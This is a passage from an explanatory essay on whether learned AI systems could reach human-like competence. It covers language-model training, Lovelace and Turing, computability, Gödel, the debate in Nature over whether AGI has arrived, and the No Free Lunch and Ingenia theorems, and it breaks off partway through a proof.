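# Does dependence on training data limit AI? Whether learned systems could match human capacities

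## What does it mean to say that training limits an AI?

Most of today's prominent AI systems get their abilities from training. Programmers build a system with adjustable numbers, feed it a very large collection of examples, called training data, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers so that the system's output fits the examples better. They do not write rules for tasks such as translating a sentence or finding a bug. Many people take this dependence on data as a reason to think that such systems can never do what humans do. The usual reply is that humans depend on evolution, upbringing and schooling, and that nobody treats this as a bar to human achievement.

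Whether the reply works depends on what the objection is, and people mean different things by it. They disagree about human-like competence, meaning the ability to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, judged by performance. Whether a machine with this competence would also be conscious is a separate question.

### How developers train a language model

The objection is mostly aimed at large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", for example, the model assigns a probability of 44 percent to "all", 33 percent to "the", and very little to "of". To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model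 again. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.

The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on stored numbers called parameters, or weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. No engineer programs the meanings of words into the model. Its parameters start out random, as *A Full Description of an LLM* explains in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

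Pretraining, the first and largest stage, replaces the random numbers with useful ones. Another page of the supplement, *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, gives an example of a single step. A medical report describes a patient who became confused and began to shake on the third day in hospital, and the next word gives the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "elevated", 20 percent to "normal" and 10 percent to other words. The word in the report is "normal".

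The standard measure of how bad that prediction was is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came. Here that is −log 0.2, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms. If the word had been "elevated", the loss would have been −log 0.7, about 0.36. Backpropagation then works backwards through the network's arithmetic to compute how a slight change in each parameter would have altered the loss. Gradient descent moves each parameter a tiny step in the direction that lowers the loss. (In practice the computer averages the loss over a batch of text before each step.) If the same report came up again, the model would give "normal" slightly more than 20 percent.

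One report does not teach the model that confused patients have normal ammonia, because the next one may well have "elevated" instead and push the parameters back. Meta trained Llama on 15.6 trillion tokens, and over that much text the parameter changes that last are the ones that match regularities in the data. Many of these are also regularities in the world that the text describes. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn arithmetic from having to complete "The square root of 4 is", and literary history from having to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*. If the text usually refers to professors as "he", the model can learn that too.

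A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on smaller and more selective data. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* describes instruction tuning, which uses instructions paired with correct responses and the same loss as pretraining. The next stage is preference alignment, in which people usually compare two possible responses and mark one as better, and developers train the model to produce the better kind. They often do this by reinforcement learning, in which the system makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, for instance by scoring whether answers to mathematics problems are right.

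The change of target from pretraining to reinforcement learning matters for any argument about limits. Pretraining trains a model to imitate text that people wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it to produce whatever scores well, even if that resembles nothing in the data.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The suspicion that a machine can only return what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. In her *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

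Lovelace did not mean the remark as a dismissal, though people often quote it as one. She opened the same note by warning that people first overrate a new subject and then undervalue it. Elsewhere she suggested that if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form, the engine might compose elaborate music of any complexity. She had also thought about dependence on data. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine needed starting values that a person had to work out first, which she considered a drawback. Yet she noted that, given the numbers one and two, it could extend a table of squares as far as anyone liked. So even in that machine the input did not limit the output, although a person had supplied the method.

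Ada Lovelace's remark was about a machine that ran on punched cards and carried out operations people had specified. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought it did not apply to machines in general. One version of the remark is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied by asking who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". His reply shows that dependence on teaching can't count against a machine unless it also counts against people, though it doesn't show that machines are original.

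Turing answered the claim that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines surprised him all the time. This is weak evidence on its own, since surprise may only reflect the observer's ignorance, and Turing admitted that his own calculations were often careless. His better argument is that people wrongly assume a mind that is given a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A machine that only works out the consequences of what it was given can therefore arrive at things that no one knew.

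Turing then proposed that engineers write a program for a child's mind and educate it, instead of trying to write one for an adult mind. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected experimenters to try one child machine after another and keep the changes that helped, as in evolution but faster. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view.

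Parts of Turing's proposal resemble current practice. He wanted to use punishments and rewards, but saw that they carry little information: a pupil taught only this way can learn no more than the number of rewards and punishments allows. He therefore wanted another channel as well, such as language. Pretraining now supplies a correction at every token, while reinforcement learning often supplies one score for a whole attempt. Turing's guess that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child was less accurate.

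### Five claims about the limits of training

The most common modern complaint about trained systems is that they need too much data. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that these models need vast amounts of text, whereas infants can build sentence structures for which they have heard no relevant examples. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) also notes that the models are trained on far more language than any human encounters. Both papers mainly address whether a language model is a good scientific model of the human mind. A system could fail that test and still match human performance in a different way. Whether it can match human competence depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how much it learns from a given amount of data, and on whether a shortfall in efficiency can be made up.

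Another complaint is that a trained system fails on cases from outside its training distribution, the source its data was drawn from. Getting new cases right is called generalisation, and the dispute is over how new they can be. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that novelty is limited to "interpolation within the convex hull of the training corpus". A convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains a set of points, so on this view a model can blend its examples but never get beyond them. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) makes the milder point that small changes to a task disrupt current models where they would not disrupt people. By contrast, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that large language models do generalise beyond their training data.

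Others say that a system cannot exceed the people whose work it learned from. This differs from the complaint about unfamiliar cases, because a system might handle situations that no one had ever recorded and still do no better than a competent person would. The claim depends on the idea that learning to predict human work amounts to imitating it, which critics of the claim deny.

Another view is that text is the wrong kind of data. Human thinking develops through contact with a physical and social world, and *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* calls the lack of such grounding perhaps the most fundamental limitation of current models for studying cognition. It predicts that the gap will show most in spatial reasoning and social understanding. Turing was not much troubled by the idea of a machine without legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence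 that education needs only some means of two-way communication. But Keller had a body and a sense of touch, so her case does not settle what text alone can do. Jurafsky and Martin consider text alone remarkably useful, but accept that vision or interaction with the world can help build stronger models.

Finally, some say that a trained system stops learning when its training ends. Riemer and Peter (2025), in *AI doesn’t really ‘learn’*, explain for general readers that ChatGPT does not change as people use it. A model can improve within a conversation by using the examples and instructions in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but its parameters stay the same. It lacks continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing earlier ones.

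### Impossible, infeasible or not yet achieved

Each of these claims can be made at three strengths. The strongest version is that something is impossible in principle, so no amount of time, data or money would help. A weaker version is that it is infeasible with realistic resources. The weakest is that current methods have not achieved it.

Lovelace distinguished impossible results from infeasible ones. Some results, she wrote, were possible to reach but required so much time, labour and money that they were almost unattainable in practice. She was describing calculation by hand, and machines have since made many such results feasible. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues draw a similar distinction today. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports, they separate the question of whether cognition can be described as computation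 from the question of whether scaling up machine learning could feasibly recreate it, and they dispute the feasibility.

The table words each claim at each strength. The entries are what a critic would be asserting, and some of them may be false.

| Claim | Impossible in principle | Infeasible with realistic resources | Not achieved by current methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | No amount of data would be enough | Enough data would cost more than anyone could pay | Today's models need far more text than a person does |
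| Fails outside its training distribution | No learner can get truly unfamiliar cases right | Preparing for unusual cases would take too much data or computing | Today's models fail after some changes that people take in their stride |
| Cannot exceed its human sources | Learning from people's work caps a system at their level | The feedback needed to go further is too slow or costly to collect | Today's models surpass people at some tasks only |
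| Text is the wrong kind of data | Text cannot carry what the senses supply | Text carries it too thinly to be worth extracting | Today's models are weaker where bodily experience matters |
| Stops learning when training ends | No trained system could go on learning | Constant retraining would cost too much | Released models keep fixed parameters between updates |

Each column requires different evidence. A claim of impossibility needs a proof, and the existing formal results need careful reading before anyone applies them to human-like competence. A claim of infeasibility needs an estimate of the resources required, which can change. A claim in the right-hand column needs only a test of current systems, but the result becomes outdated when better systems arrive.

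People can easily move between the columns without noticing, as the article by Riemer and Peter shows. They begin with a fact about products on sale in 2025, that the model stops learning once developers have trained it. A few lines later they say that being pre-trained means language models are "always stuck in time", which sounds like a permanent property. They then say that updates require "highly costly retraining", which is a point about money. Yet they have just said that systems which learn as they go "do exist", though typically for a single task. Their practical advice, to check what the assistant tells you, requires only the weakest of these claims, but a reader could come away believing the strongest, that AI cannot learn. Research papers do this too. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) moves from findings about existing models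 to the conclusion that the current approach is "inherently limited".

Turing thought people conclude that machines are necessarily clumsy and narrow because the thousands they have seen are. He thought many of those limits came merely from small storage. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that something is affordable, or likely to happen soon, because nobody has proved it impossible.

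AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, care whether training limits AI because many of their forecasts assume that learned systems can reach or pass human competence. If training kept systems below that level, it would rule out the scenarios in which they outmanoeuvre people or take over scientific research, though a less capable system could still do damage. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose warnings are among the starkest, deny in If Anyone Builds It that training on human text is a fundamental limitation, but they say they don't know whether language models in particular will ever be able to automate scientific and technological progress.

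## Why would human-like competence be possible in principle?

The main reason to think a machine could match human competence is that people have it and people are physical systems. This is an existence proof, because one working example is enough to show that a thing can exist. Extending the argument from brains to trained machines takes four premises.

1. The brain is a physical system, and human competence comes from what it does.
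2. A computer can calculate, or closely approximate, whatever part of the brain's activity matters for competence.
3. A neural network with suitable parameters can carry out that calculation.
4. A search process can find such parameters. Evolution followed by learning has already produced one kind of system with human competence.

If all four steps hold, a trained system could in principle reach human-like competence, though getting there might still cost too much. Someone who thinks that reasoning depends on an immaterial soul will reject the first step. Most other critics accept that the brain is physical and object to a later step.

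### Can a computer do what the brain does?

A function is computable if some step-by-step procedure gives the right output for every input in a finite time. Mathematicians have proved that some functions are not computable. For example, no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable. No such argument has won general acceptance. He allows one possible exception, the felt quality of experience, but that is a separate question from competence.

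Rapaport also points out that the brain need not be a computer, as long as a computer can get the same results. He discusses an example from the AI researcher Aaron Sloman, who asks how the numbers of corners, edges and faces change when one corner is sliced off a solid with flat faces and no dents. People can find the answer by picturing the cut, and Sloman doubts that digital computers can replicate this way of thinking. But the answer is easy to compute. If d edges meet at the corner, the cut adds one face, d edges and d − 1 corners, so a cube ends up with 7 faces, 15 edges and 10 corners. A person had to discover that rule first, though, so for Rapaport's position to hold, some program must also be able to discover such rules, by whatever method.

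He accepts that nobody has shown that all of cognition is computable, and he offers the claim as a working hypothesis. His final conclusion, that there is no reason to believe AI will not succeed, is stronger than his argument supports, because he sets physical limits aside and a computable function can still take longer to compute than the universe has existed.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that digital systems will never show human-level intelligence because they can only run what mathematics can simulate, according to the summary in *In Our Own Image* (2024), a collection of responses to their work. This conclusion also requires the premise that mathematics cannot simulate the human mind, which they regard as too complex a system to model. Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on how exact the simulation has to be. Forecasters cannot tell whether it will rain in Manchester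 on a particular day next year, because small errors in the starting measurements grow, yet their models still generate realistic weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might within seconds stop matching the person it was copied from, yet still reason as well as that person does. To rule out human-like competence, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that even this looser kind of simulation is impossible.

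### What the universal approximation theorem leaves out

Even if the brain's relevant behaviour is computable, neural networks might be the wrong kind of machine for it. The usual reply is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved one version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another that year.

Let f be any continuous function that takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a single number. Choose any margin of error ε greater than zero, however small. Then there is a network of the form

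g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

whose output differs from f(x) by less than ε for every input x in that range. Each term is one artificial neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through σ, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The a's, w's and b's are the network's parameters.

The case of a single input shows why this works. A large weight makes the S-curve so steep that it is almost a step. Subtracting one step from another that starts slightly earlier leaves a narrow block. Blocks of the right heights, placed side by side like the bars of a bar chart, can approximate any continuous curve, and narrower blocks approximate it more closely. Text, images and sounds can be turned into numbers, so the theorem covers many tasks.

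The theorem puts no limit on N, the number of neurons. With ten divisions per input, the bar-chart method needs 100 blocks for two inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better constructions need far fewer for many functions of practical interest, but proving this takes mathematics beyond the theorem.

More importantly for trained systems, the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that gradient descent will find them from a limited number of examples. Many functions fit the same examples but disagree elsewhere, and which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learner favour some generalisations over others. The theorem also does not cover inputs outside the chosen range.

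Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, but this does not show that fitting polynomials will produce a mind. The universal approximation theorem answers the worry that neural networks cannot represent the required functions, but leaves open whether they can learn them.

### Evolution as evidence that search can work

The philosopher David Chalmers gave two arguments for human-level AI in *The Singularity* (2010). In one, the emulation argument, he reasoned that the human brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it, meaning copy its workings in a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If they do, there will be AI of at least human level. He concluded that such AI will arrive within centuries unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

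This argument has little bearing on training, since an emulation would copy a finished brain instead of learning from data. Chalmers's evolution argument is more relevant. Evolution produced human intelligence through mechanical variation and selection, without any foresight. If a process that unintelligent could do it, people should in principle be able to do it too, and much faster, because they can use their intelligence to guide the search. He acknowledged possible objections, for instance that evolution might have needed a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck.

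Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom developed the point about luck in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose that intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten, or on only one in 10³⁰. If the universe is large enough, there will be observers in both cases, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. We therefore cannot infer from our existence alone whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth was easy or almost miraculous. This is called an observation selection effect, because the evidence comes only from places where someone exists to collect it.

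Shulman and Bostrom then looked for evidence that the effect does not undermine. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, and the last ancestor that octopuses shared with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Human observers could have existed without clever octopuses, so the separate evolution of similar abilities suggests that evolution can reach some kinds of intelligence without extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the step from clever animals to people who do science. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that such evidence can answer the objection partly or wholly, depending on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is disputed.

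Their objection weakens the claim that human-level AI should be fairly easy to build, but not the claim that it is possible, because evolution did produce human intelligence, even if by luck. Engineers also do not have to repeat evolution's whole search. They can train systems on text written by people, whom that search produced. Children also learn a great deal from other people, however much the genome can carry.

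### Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that minds can do what no computer can comes from logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them, and it is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes basic arithmetic contains a statement that it can neither prove nor refute. He constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, G would be false. So if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

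The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. He reasoned that every computer is a formal system in physical form, so each one has a statement that it cannot prove but that a person can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose gave another version of the argument in 1989.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam published the year before Lucas's paper, is that a person cannot see as much as Lucas supposed. A person can establish that G is true if the system is consistent, but so can a computer. Asserting G outright requires knowing that the system is consistent, which Gödel showed cannot be proved within the system. People have no advantage here if the system is complicated enough to model a human mind, because nobody could inspect all of it and confirm that it never contradicts itself. Rapaport adds that a different computer could prove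 that the first one's G was unprovable, and reports that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

Turing had noticed in 1951 that a mathematician might answer questions on which a given machine fails. He also thought mathematicians could not sometimes hit on an entirely new method without also making mistakes. Trained networks make mistakes too. A language model's output is not restricted to statements that follow from consistent axioms, so Gödel's theorem does not directly limit the truths it might produce. If Lucas were right, his argument would count against every computer, including one whose programmers wrote each rule by hand, so it has no special bearing on training data.

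### Fodor and the cost of context

The philosopher Jerry Fodor also argued from principle, but his worry was more practical. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, he criticized the classical computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of operations on mental symbols according to their form. He argued that mental representations have context-dependent features that the theory cannot account for (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008, *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*). For example, the same belief that the trains are not running matters a great deal to someone planning a journey and hardly at all to someone planning dinner. Fodor thought this made it impossible for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, to reason abductively as humans do, by inferring the best explanation.

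Ludwig and Schneider call Fodor's argument self-defeating. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, replies that a mind can be a computational system without having the architecture of a Turing machine. A cruder answer is to have the program check all its beliefs each time it draws a conclusion. That would work in principle, but Fodor remarked that what is possible in principle is of no practical use. A hundred beliefs have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and people have far more than a hundred beliefs.

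Fodor was right that this matters, because a possible machine that nobody could run is no use. But he was writing about systems that apply rules to separate symbols. Today's language models calculate each word's representation from the words around it. Computation can therefore take context into account from the start, though this does not show that the models are good at abduction. A stronger case for infeasibility would need a result about learning itself, such as the Ingenia Theorem, which Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues offer as a proof that learning human-like systems from data is intractable.

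### The argument from what AI systems already do

These arguments are all about what could exist. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current large language models already have general intelligence. If they are right, no further argument is needed to show that it is possible.

General intelligence is commonly defined as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Under this definition, a system needs breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each. It does not have to be perfect, since no person is, or work the way a human brain does.

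The evidence falls into three tiers, as Erika Johnson describes in the University of California's account of the article. The lowest is passing the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person. In a test that other researchers at the university's San Diego campus reported in March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third, superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two.

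Chen and colleagues then reason by inference to the best explanation. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their point that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We judge people by their conversation and how they solve problems, and conclude that they are intelligent because this explains what they do. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines.

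They also reply to the objection that models need far more examples than children do, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is a good answer about competence that a system already has, but it is less help in predicting what a system will be able to learn next, since a slow learner can run out of material. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects in the comments on Daily Nous that the gap is too large for such a comparison. She thinks the simplest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern while a language model relies on the sheer amount of data.

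Another objection is that models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. A blog post about the article, *To what extent is it true that "All intelligence, human or artificial …"?*, discusses the broader principle that every intelligence has to learn by finding patterns in correlational data, which record what occurs together without anyone changing something to see what happens. The principle is too strong if it means that people learn only in this way, because a child who pushes a cup off a table is running a small experiment. It is more plausible that any learner has to find structure in its experience, and if so, a model's reliance on patterns is not in itself an objection. Testing is needed to find out whether the structure a model finds carries over to new problems.

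Critics also say that models lack a world model, an internal representation of how the world works. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. They cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to dismiss the objection that models have no body. But Hawking's illness began in adulthood, after he had learned about the world in the ordinary way. Daniel Story, another commenter on the Daily Nous post, points out that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent in defining general intelligence by what humans can do while calling it biased to count the human tasks that involve movement.

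### Does the performance show general intelligence?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his colleagues Quattrociocchi and Capraro replied in *Nature* that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that Chen and colleagues have redefined artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They say the term used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar circumstances, which strong results on standard tests do not establish. A model trained on material that closely resembles the tests can do well on them but worse in real settings only modestly different from the tests.

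They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do the same with new ones. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, language models and human evaluators judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same final classification. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently withheld a firm judgement, while the models tended to give a confident one.

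This objection is serious by the standard Chen and colleagues use, because a process that differs from the human one may give different results on untested cases. But better systems could overcome it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues list failings of models as of early 2026, including trouble with long chains of reasoning and reliance on people to set up tasks and correct errors. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, but that is a forecast, and firms can be slow to use a capable technology.

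The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the inference itself in another comment on the Daily Nous post. He argues that a large enough table listing a reply to every possible input would pass any typed test without being intelligent at all. He adds that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available information, including how the system came about, and we know that a human brain produced the person's answers but not the computer's.

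Maudlin is right that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence, but the table does not explain how actual models work. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of a hundred words, while Llama 3.1 has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, so it can't be storing a separate reply to each input. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large and says that his point was conceptual. He thinks language models show that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table and still produce generally good outputs.

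In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) proposes a rival explanation. He argues that we know language models work by predicting tokens through statistical optimisation, and that this explains their behaviour without invoking intelligence, whereas we have no such account of the human mind. He does not think AGI is impossible in principle, but to establish that a system had achieved it, he would want behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

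No physical system that people understood well enough could meet that demand. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person does in terms of neurons, Vannacci's test would give them no grounds for calling the person intelligent. His account of the models is also incomplete, because token prediction describes what developers train a model to do, not what calculation the trained parameters perform. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

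### Is performance enough without understanding?

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim in *Nature* to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects that approach altogether in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He says that Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence is circular, because a "cognitive" task usually just means one that takes intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would fail to rule out pyrite. For Feser, the essence of intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

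He denies that there is any best explanation to look for. We know that stage magicians only simulate magic, however convincing the trick, because they use sleight of hand. He argues that computers likewise only simulate understanding, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. The distinction between form and meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for manipulating Chinese characters. His written replies convince people outside that he knows Chinese, yet he doesn't understand what he writes.

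One difficulty is that neurons also respond only to physical signals. A reader who commented on Feser's post asked how people come to grasp meanings if the signals they learn language from are physical too. Anyone who accepts that the brain is a physical system needs to answer that question before using the argument against computers alone.

Even if Feser is right about understanding, his argument doesn't show that AI's performance is limited. He says that AI programs often give themselves away by missing nuances of meaning, but he allows that more data or better algorithms might fix this, which in his view would produce a more convincing simulation. For some tasks, a convincing simulation is enough. As Rapaport points out, a computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach really does write music, whatever its quality.

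## Has anyone proved that human-like competence cannot be learned?

Nobody has produced a proof that specialists generally accept. Two theorems that often come up in the debate are, unlike Gödel's, about learning itself. The No Free Lunch theorem is correct, but it describes a world with no patterns to learn. The Ingenia Theorem, from 2024, is presented as a proof that nobody can create a human-like system from data in a realistic amount of time.

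### The No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose a learner has to discover a yes/no rule about strings of three digits, each 0 or 1. There are eight such strings, and a rule can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The learner has seen that the right answer is yes for 011 and 101, and no for 000, 001, 010 and 100. It has not seen the answers for 110 and 111.

Four of the 256 rules fit these examples.

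| Answer yes if … | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|
| at least two bits are 1 | yes | yes |
| exactly two bits are 1 | yes | no |
| the last bit is 1 and so is at least one other | no | yes |
| the last bit is 1 and so is exactly one other | no | no |

A learner that prefers the first rule will answer yes to both unseen strings. It gets two right if the first rule is the true one, one right if the second or third is, and none right if the fourth is. If all four rules are equally likely, it averages one out of two. Every other pair of answers has the same average, so the learner does no better than guessing at random.

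David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. If every possible rule is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average score on cases they have not seen, however much data they have. For example, suppose a rule labels each of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits "yes" or "no". A learner that had seen the labels of a million strings would still average 50 percent on the remaining 48,576.

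In such a world, neither AI nor people could generalise. Past sunrises would give us no reason to expect one tomorrow. So the theorem can't show that machines are worse off than people. It also doesn't describe our world, where some rules are far more common than others. The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that whether induction works is a contingent fact about the universe. Anyone who thinks it fails in our universe needs empirical evidence.

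### What inductive bias adds

Suppose the first rule in the table is true 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The learner that answers yes twice now averages 80 percent accuracy, while the one that answers no twice averages 20 percent. Both learners saw the same six examples, and the first does better only because its inductive bias suits this world better.

Photographs are a practical example. Almost all images made of randomly coloured pixels would look like static, but in real photographs neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Convolutional neural networks apply the same small filters to every part of an image, so what they learn about an edge in one corner also applies to the rest of the image. Their designers only had to build in a preference that fits how images work, without describing a cat.

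A simple calculation shows how much a good bias can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose, for the strings of 20 bits again, that a program only 1,000 bits long computes the true rule. The learner considers only programs of that length and finds one that fits m randomly chosen examples. A program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance of at most e^(−εm) of fitting them all. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of this length, so the chance that any of the bad ones fits is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × e^(−εm). For m = 70,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.1 percent. The learner can therefore be about 99.9 percent confident that its program is wrong on at most 1 percent of cases, after seeing less than 7 percent of the possible strings.

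This result has two conditions. The new cases must come from the same source as the examples. And the learner must actually find a program that fits, which could mean searching through about 10³⁰¹ candidates. A learner can have plenty of data and still face a hopeless search. (The universal approximation theorem doesn't help here, since it only shows that suitable parameters exist.)

### How the Ingenia Theorem works

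Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that the search for a program that would produce human-like AI is hopeless. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that such a program exists. They mainly dispute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia has perfect examples of human behaviour, with no errors or irrelevant details, and can use any machine learning method at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The job, which they call AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

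- A situation s is a string of up to n bits that contains all the relevant information. A behaviour b is another string of bits.
- D is the distribution that the examples come from, each of them a pair (s, b).
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might display in situation s.
- K is the largest program that Ingenia has room to store.

Ingenia must find a program for an algorithm A, no longer than K, such that

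Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would do so, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. Ingenia's method only has to work with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

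Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and a person might display any of four. A random choice would be one of those four 0.3906 percent of the time. If situations are 1,000 bits long, a margin of 1/n² over chance is one in a million, so a score of 0.3907 percent would count as success. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low on purpose, because if even this is infeasible, a convincing imitation of a person must be too.

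They then argue that AI-by-Learning is intractable, which means that no method can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For an input of n bits, a method that takes n² steps takes four times as long when n doubles, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps takes twice as long with each added bit and soon becomes too slow to use.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which does not involve people. A solver can draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The solver knows that one of two things is true and has to say which. Either some fast program of size k or less predicts y from x every time, or no program of that size, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss. In the second case, the best possible score is 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000 and c = 1/2, that is above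 one half by about one part in three billion.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved a result that implies that telling perfection from chance is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as fitting exams into a timetable without clashes. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the Ingenia Theorem also depends on that belief.

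The two problems are connected by a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, set K equal to k, and let M learn from the samples.
3. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the program that scores best.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

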